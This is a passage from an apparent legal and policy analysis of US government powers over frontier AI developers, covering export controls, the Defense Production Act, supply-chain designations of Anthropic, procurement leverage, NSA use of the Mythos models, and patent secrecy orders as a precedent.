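| Defense Production Act: priority orders (due to expire December 11) | The order serves national defence | Requiring use, perhaps directing development | Ordinary federal courts | Threatened, Anthropic in February 2026 |
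| Defense Production Act: demands for information (same expiry) | The information is needed to carry out the act, including studies of industry | Seeing | Ordinary federal courts | Yes, in 2024 |
| Emergency economic powers (in force) | A national emergency arising largely abroad | Choosing foreign recipients | Courts have enforced an exemption for information | No known case |
| Supply-chain exclusion (in force) | An adversary could sabotage or subvert the product | None directly, but strong leverage | Restricted by statute | Yes, Anthropic in 2026 |
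| Procurement terms (in force) | The term serves the buying agency's needs | Whatever the seller accepts to keep the sale | Covers published terms, hardly a classified test | Yes, in Pentagon contracts |
| Seizure with compensation (no general statute) | Depends on the statute | Owning | Courts can block it or set the price | No known case |

### When the model stays on its owner's servers

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company, in confidence, that a named item now needs an export licence. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of particular chips to China. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. A chip company exports a chip by shipping it, but Anthropic's model stayed where it was while customers typed questions and got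 answers back, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic had exported anything.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One provision lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the concern about military intelligence had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the order covered every foreign national, so even a Canadian accountant lost access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the letter never said which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

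Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* makes a similar objection. Commerce sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, but they usually concern particular buyers who might be working on weapons, and nobody had seen one this broad.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might claim to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, but how plausible depends on which of these it meant to control.

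The claim over the weights is the strongest, because whoever gets them gets the technology itself. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so Commerce could probably stop Anthropic's foreign staff from handling the weights. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them wouldn't affect customers.

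The claim over answers is more inventive. The regulations define technology partly as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer containing working attack code might count, and the customer does receive it. But Harvard Law Review observes that the letter named two models, not a type of answer. Mayer Brown adds that the letter didn't identify the controlled items the models were supposedly needed for. Most answers, such as recipes or cover letters, have nothing to do with any controlled item.

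The last and broadest claim is that letting a foreigner use the model "releases" it. BIS's past statements count against this. In 2016 it said that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access alone isn't one. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the use of software over the cloud as something other than an export, and according to Mayer Brown these were still on the bureau's website in June. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt.

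Commerce's best reply is that if a foreign lab can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation, then letting the lab ask questions does hand over some of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. BIS has therefore tolerated a risk of laborious copying before. The comparison may understate the present risk, however, because Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs extracted its models' abilities through distillation, and those warnings are among the best evidence for the government's case.

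Anthropic would have a similar problem if it relied on the exception for software that is already widely disseminated, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. Huge numbers of people had used Fable 5, but none of them could download it. Anthropic would be in an awkward position if it argued that the model was widely disseminated while also arguing that customers never receive it.

A judge may never have to choose between these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge unreasonable agency actions. Challengers must instead show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they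 acted unreasonably by exaggerating a jailbreak. Foreign customers had even less protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models and had no contractual remedy.

### How little the June letter required officials to know

According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials regarded the findings of Amazon's researchers as "proof", and Amodei's arguments reportedly didn't change their minds. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort". An outside company's report was enough for the government to impose the controls, and the letter didn't have to include any evidence.

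The same power let officials decide who got a model back first. The June 26 letter that restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no trusted way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds one. Just Security suspects that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have only private, one-off orders. Mayer Brown describes an alternative under existing law. Once officials identified the technical features that make a model worrying, BIS could publish a control that applied to every developer, using a holding category for items not yet on its permanent list.

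Officials could hardly write such a rule without studying several developers' models. Inside access would therefore help the government write a general export-control rule that companies could read in advance, though it wouldn't add a new power to stop a product. A published threshold might reach many more models than a letter to one company, so a developer that Commerce had never thought of contacting could be worse off.

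### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the government more control than export law does. Lawfare reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened on February 24, 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Within days, the administration apparently dropped the idea and turned to the supply-chain designation.

The act lets the president make a company accept a government contract and put it ahead of other work if he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute applies those findings to control over a material's general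 distribution to civilians, so an order for one agency's own use might not need them.

How far the act reaches depends on what the government orders. Rozenshtein, writing in February, thought its ambiguities "cut both ways". If Anthropic already sells a model to businesses, an order to sell the same model to the Pentagon resembles the orders the act was written for. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would require a different product, so the government would be directing development as well as requiring use. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

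For now, the act reaches a model on sale more easily than one that a company keeps to itself. Commerce's regulations on priority orders let a supplier refuse an order for something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A model that has never left the company seems to fit that description. But the executive branch wrote these regulations and could rewrite them.

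These powers are also temporary. Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it to December 11 in a funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump was still using it in late October to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The act had lapsed for some weeks a year earlier. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but existing ones continue.

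A bill to renew the act for five years would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The president declares national emergencies himself, so the bill would add one public step but would not stop a determined president.

### Demanding access by law

The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when needed to carry out the act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Most uses are routine. Newsroom America's items on the act include a November 2026 survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back industrial 3D printing.

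This is the one part of the act that officials have used on AI developers. In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that it had used the act to make the developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The reporting rule that the government later abandoned would have made such reports routine.

A state without access can therefore demand some, though it isn't clear how much. A survey about training runs resembles what the act has always been used for. A demand to run a helpful-only model for three weeks would be new, and a company could argue in court that it goes beyond a study of industry. A developer that refuses a voluntary preview still has to consider that officials might come back with a subpoena.

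### Emergency powers and exclusion from the supply chain

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. It fits AI better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers it a weaker basis for the June order. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Federal judges relied on that amendment in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The act also gives the government little power over an American company that serves only Americans.

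Supply-chain exclusion takes away a company's customers. This makes it expensive to refuse officials, but it doesn't let them run the company's model or decide when the company releases it. The Pentagon used a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, against Anthropic, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a product used in national security systems. That description is an odd fit for a company that refuses certain uses of its model, and by late June a court had temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation under the statute. The dispute that led to it was over contract terms and didn't depend on anything officials had found inside an unreleased model.

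### Buying as a way of regulating

The government can also put conditions on what it buys. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) describes three ways federal purchasing could make the preview under Executive Order 14409 compulsory, even if the order's promise of no licensing is sincere.

1. Congress could write the condition into law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so a rule for federal buyers changed what everyone else could buy.
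2. The president could order it. The White House budget office would turn his order into guidance, and the agencies would turn the guidance into contract clauses. This has already happened with his order against "woke AI". The Energy Department told its contracting officers to insert a clause on the subject and warned that a company could lose its contract for breaking it.
3. An agency could do it with no new rule at all, by giving bidders credit for having gone through the preview.

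The third way is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose two companies offer similar models at the same price, and only one model has been through the preview. The agency rates that one as less risky and buys it. The losing company will probably join the preview before the next competition, though nobody has ordered it to. Once most bidders have joined, the agency can make the preview a minimum requirement and few will object. Tillipman compares this with FedRAMP, the federal security review programme for cloud services, which started as guidance, became a practical condition for selling to the government, and was later written into statute.

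A developer that refuses federal contracts may still have to meet the government's terms, because its model may be inside software that another company sells to an agency. That company has to certify that it meets the terms and can face fraud claims if a supplier's failure makes the certification false, so it passes the terms on to its suppliers.

Some of Tillipman's evidence shows the limits of this power. Contractors fought the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for years, and they narrowed and delayed it. AI companies and their allies got the preview shortened from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order. A company that can do without federal business, direct or indirect, can still refuse. Tillipman was writing in June, before the agencies had built the framework, so her account of the preview's future is a forecast.

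Unlike the June letter, procurement needs the test, because an agency can't reward companies for going through a review that doesn't exist. Most buyers can't judge a model's hacking ability themselves, so Tillipman expects them to rely on a central assessment, and the NSA's classified designation gives them one. The designation only means that a model is dangerous enough for special handling, but buyers can attach consequences to it. A losing bidder can challenge the published terms of a competition, but may have no way to challenge the secret benchmark behind them. Procurement is the strongest case for the critics' claim that inspection turns into control, though the control would reach companies through their sales and would take years to build.

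### Taking the company, or a copy of the model

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no such power, either by statute or as commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

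Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Lutnick's letter cited a statute, so the dispute is over how far that statute reaches. A president who sent officials to run OpenAI without citing a statute would be much closer to Truman's position.

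A president today might be in a worse legal position than Truman was. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still contained a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers had dismissed as too cumbersome for the steel crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Ackerman's plan to take the AI companies from their owners relies on this act, which no longer allows it. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a narrower law that is still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. No court seems to have decided whether a data centre is a "plant" or a set of model weights is an "article" under that section.

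If Congress did authorize a seizure, the government would have to pay the owners. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment allows the state to take private property for public use, but not "without just compensation", which rules out Ackerman's wish that the owners get nothing. Going by the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving away, the whole company was worth about $860 billion. The Pentagon's entire request for Defense Production Act spending in 2027 was about $30 billion, so Congress would have to vote for the rest.

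A copy of the weights might cost far less. Courts generally measure compensation by what the owner has lost. A developer whose weights an agency has copied still has its own copy and can keep selling access, so the government could argue that the developer has lost very little. The developer would answer that much of a secret's value comes from nobody else having it.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticides, bears on that argument. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data it considered trade secrets. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and that the government might owe compensation if it used or disclosed data after promising confidentiality. But Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed such use or disclosure. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives the government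 a preview of a model under terms allowing wider use may have no right to compensation if the government later appropriates the model for that use.

The Takings Clause offers little protection against a suspension. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Anthropic would have been unlikely to win compensation for an 18-day suspension.

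### What changes when the model is secret

Inside access adds little to a government's power over products already on sale, because a tip from a competitor or customer can lead to a government letter the same week. Officials need even less to exclude a company from the supply chain, because they can base that decision on the company's attitude.

The argument that a government can already control models without inside access is much less convincing for internal models. Lutnick's letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but he could not have named a model he didn't know existed. He could have tried to describe one, for instance as any model better at hacking than Mythos 5, but the company would then have decided which of its systems fit the description. A priority order also has to specify what the company must supply, and a government has to know which model it wants before it can take it.

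The best legal objection to the June letter, that customers' remote use of a model may not be an export, is also weaker for internal models because they have no outside customers. The people involved are staff, and some are foreign nationals who handle the weights, which both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review regard as the clearest case for control. An official who learned of an internal model would have a stronger legal basis for using export law than Lutnick had. The official couldn't shut the project down, since Americans could continue it, but removing the foreign researchers might slow it badly. Rozenshtein warns that those researchers could include the people needed to fix whatever worried the government.

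Officials could learn of the model without a voluntary preview. A former employee might tell them, or they could demand information under the Defense Production Act. The power to make that demand depends on Congress renewing it, since it isn't among the few sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as having no expiry date.

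## Whether testing a model leads to military and intelligence use

An official who examines a model, with or without the developer's consent, may later want to use it. This is less likely for many hazards. For example, a tester who learns that a model can help make a nerve agent has no lawful reason to make any. Use is more likely with hacking, because governments do it as part of their official work, and few agencies do more of it than the NSA.

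### One agency with two missions

The NSA protects the networks that carry American military and intelligence secrets. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* notes that the agency also intercepts foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks on adversaries. Both jobs begin with a search for flaws in software. Suppose the NSA asks a model to examine a popular email program, and the model finds an unknown flaw and writes code that exploits it. The agency can use that result for defense or for spying. It can warn the maker, which will repair the program for everyone, including foreign governments, or it can say nothing and use the flaw to read foreign mail, which leaves American users exposed as well.

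A serious test of hacking ability also requires the model to hack something. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, it gave the model access to simulated networks and told it to attack them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos became the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company. The institute concluded that the model can exploit systems with weak security and advised organizations to install updates and control access, but an intelligence officer could use the same finding to choose targets.

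Testers learn even more from models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had also received internal security information and access to its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. When their access ends, testers lose the model but still know which instructions worked, which tools to connect and how to tell real flaws from false alarms.

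This know-how may be almost as useful as the model. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which teams from nine public bodies spent a month searching published government code with frontier models. They reported 407 findings, some already known, for £13,000 in model fees. One team ran every program through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. The organizers concluded that with a good setup, many models slightly behind the frontier do about as well as the best ones. If the same is true of attacks, which the trial didn't test, an agency could learn its methods on an unreleased model and then apply them to one that anybody can buy. A rule against using the tested model would do little to prevent that.

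### How the NSA got Mythos

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations through Project Glasswing, its partner programme for finding and fixing software flaws, and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was using the model, citing two sources, one of whom said the agency was among the unnamed partners. Three days earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quoted an official saying the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model". So officials were justifying access as evaluation at about the time the NSA began using the model.

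According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems and then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's. The *Financial Times* reported that by early June the agency was exploring offensive operations. Paganini's (2026) *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* adds that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use the model. Two people familiar with the arrangement thought Mythos would be useful against networks in countries such as China or Iran. It isn't clear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* states more firmly that the NSA was already using Mythos for offence. The agency would neither confirm nor deny any of this.

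If the reports are right, the NSA went from checking its own networks to planning attacks in about two months, which is the progression critics of access fear. The Microsoft stage is the hardest to classify because governments everywhere run Microsoft's software, so a flaw in it endangers the United States but also offers a way into other countries' networks. None of the reports covers what the agency did with the flaws it found.

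But the NSA apparently got the model from a company's partner programme, and none of these reports traces its supply to the testing agreement between Anthropic and CAISI. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued supply. The NSA kept the model partly because intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, while Mythos could run on older chips. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* mentions a secret $9 billion request to fix the shortage. With better computers, the agency might have chosen a different supplier, whatever its testers thought of Mythos.

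Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, although the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. A US official reportedly said that the agency's red teams, the staff who attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. So for at least some of its work, the NSA could use the model but did not have custody of it, and it lost access when Anthropic withdrew the product.

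The same article reports Senator Mark Warner's claim that the NSA's director told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood an account of the red teams' exercises. Even if the official is right, the two missions are hard to separate, because the red teams had to practise breaking into networks to defend them.

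None of this looks like appropriation, since Anthropic reportedly sent its own engineers to help. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have given up a principle under pressure, even if the Pentagon's ban left it in no position to refuse the NSA, because its terms for military users had allowed offensive cyber operations before the ban. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's demands were about protecting American citizens, and spying on China or Iran doesn't threaten that protection.

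### The two uses Anthropic refused

The ban arose from a contract negotiation. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

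Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to these limits only by contract. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people on its own, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

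The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It and Anthropic disagreed mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used. The America First Policy Institute makes the best case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that elected leaders answer for the conduct of war, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

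Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Lin later observed that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger to national security. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even outside their military work.

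Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department used a rarely used statute, though Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

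Hegseth's department already knew from long use how good Claude was, and it objected to the terms. The judges who first heard the case in Washington wrote that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The case is the most aggressive attempt so far to force a developer to serve military ends. It therefore supports the rival explanation, that governments pressure companies whose products they want, whether or not they have seen those companies' unreleased models.

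### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Main ground | Officials punished the company for its speech | Officials had enough evidence of a security risk |
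| Early December 2026 | Struck down | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Lin found very little support for the designation. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had claimed that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models, then dropped the claim. Their remaining argument was that they couldn't trust a company that criticized them in the press. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, broken the statute, and denied Anthropic a fair hearing.

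The appeals court required the government to show less. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require any sign of malice, only that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. That reasoning could apply to nearly every AI supplier, since they all train their models and most update them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same judges had declined in April to suspend the designation while the case went on because they were reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war.

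Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

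Despite the designation, Anthropic raised a record sum when it sold shares to the public in November. The day after trading began, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two uses described in Lin's order. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't using it for "war activities" or for anything the company had refused.

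### What the June memorandum asks for

Trump turned some of the Pentagon's demands into general policy on June 5, three days after his executive order on model previews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could adopt new models quickly from several suppliers and close the gap between the models already on sale to the public and those their own staff can use. No clause requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

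Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even where those companies are only subcontractors. An agency head can make exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements.

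Anthropic's two restrictions might not break the first rule. A contract clause can't switch anything off, and Lin found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the government deployed them. But an official who disliked the restrictions could argue that they "prevent use". Either way, the penalty is a lost sale, so the memorandum gives the government leverage but not the power to require use.

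The memorandum bars unlawful surveillance, but that doesn't address Amodei's objection that some lawful surveillance could go too far. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and part of it was to be a classified annex.

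The NSA's role matters most to whether testing leads to use. Its director was to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and the agency was to help willing companies protect their best models, for example through joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. The NSA also has a role in the classified benchmarking of new models, so the same agency may test a model, help guard it and then use it. Trump also told the agencies to set up shared exchanges for passing models and data between classified networks. A model that one agency had obtained for testing could reach users who had no part in the original agreement if it entered such an exchange, which the memorandum neither provides for nor forbids.

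### Separating testers from users

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a civilian body like CAISI. Unlike the NSA, neither runs intelligence or military operations in which it could use a model it has tested. But both test for abilities that matter to national security, and the agencies most interested in the results are the ones that could use those abilities.

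In Britain the testers and the security services work closely together. The National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and the NSA's closest counterpart. The centre's specialists and the institute's worked with government departments in the weekly sessions that produced the 407 findings, and the institute calls the centre's staff its "colleagues". According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. So a British security service does seem to have got an unreleased model through a testing body. The British work that officials have described was defensive, and it led departments to fix every critical weakness the teams found.

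In the United States, CAISI's separation from the NSA made little difference in the case of Mythos, because the NSA could get the model from Anthropic. Separating testers from operational staff restrains an agency only if the agency has no other way to get the model. That condition is more likely to hold when a company keeps a model entirely to itself than when it offers the model to partners.

A civilian tester can also lose its access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic didn't let the British institute examine the model before its launch on September 1, although similar American organizations could. The company had never left the institute out before. Partners who received Mythos 5.1 got a version with relaxed safeguards, so an intelligence agency in a partner programme could have much of a tester's access without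 doing any testing.

### Access compared with sales

Most of the military use on record came through sales. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and later in the war with Iran, after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. By May the Pentagon had signed large AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It could have made all of these purchases even if no official had ever tested a model before release.

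The NSA's use of Mythos is the main exception. The agency received privileged access and within weeks was reportedly interested in using the model for attacks. But Anthropic had already advertised that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so the NSA would probably have sought the model without Glasswing and started using it later. Early access seems to have given it a head start of some weeks or months and a chance to practise. This estimate relies on anonymous accounts of one secret agency, and any agency that had quietly moved a model from testing to operations would be unlikely to disclose it.

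A contrast within the Defense Department supports the same conclusion. The NSA, which is part of the department, reportedly had Anthropic's engineers in its offices while the department was telling judges that the company was a security risk. Both had plenty of opportunity to see what Claude could do. The NSA apparently wanted uses that Anthropic was willing to support, while Hegseth wanted a contract that would also have allowed two uses the company was unwilling to support.

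## What happened in other industries that governments inspected

Governments examined private inventions, loan books and reactors long before AI models existed, and some of the officials involved wanted the things they examined. Six cases are similar enough to AI to help answer whether access leads to control: patents, cryptography research, atomic energy, nuclear power plants, banks and the weapons inspections in Iraq. The order of events matters because in some cases the government had control before it had inspectors.

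### Patent applications

Anyone who applies for an American patent shows the invention to the government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens each application and sends those that might affect national security to a defence agency. If the agency decides that publication would be harmful, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and can't tell anyone about the invention without permission. Someone who knowingly breaks the order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. An order lasts a year, but the agency can ask for any number of renewals.

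At the latest count, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to Hansen's *Your patent sucks* (2026). Hansen, a patent attorney, had never come across one in more than 25 years of practice. The figures for earlier years come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which gets them from the USPTO. The number of new orders in 2025 comes from an anonymous web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which must have been updated since, but the number is consistent with the totals before and after it.

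| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 | 18% |

Private inventors, who neither work for the government nor hold a contract with it, received 94 of the 776 new orders in these six years, or about 12%. The jump in 2024 came from the government's own inventors and contractors, mostly on behalf of the Navy and the Air Force. The NSA asked for only two orders in the five years to 2024.

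Few private inventors receive such an order, but the risk is much higher for applications that agencies review. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article (Nestor 2026), calculates an average of 15 such orders a year. Americans and foreigners together file about 600,000 patent applications a year, so roughly one in 40,000 ends this way. Most of those applications have nothing to do with defence. In the 1990s, agencies imposed orders on 5 to 10% of the applications they reviewed, and a frontier AI model has more in common with the reviewed applications than with the rest.

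An inventor who wants a secrecy order lifted can petition the USPTO, which forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary. An order is hard to argue against without knowing the reason for it, and the list of subjects that trigger a review is classified. The last list to become public in full dates from 1971 and, as Nestor points out, included inflatable boats and solar generators. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the USPTO expected about five petitions a year to lift an order, very few compared with the more than 6,500 orders in force.

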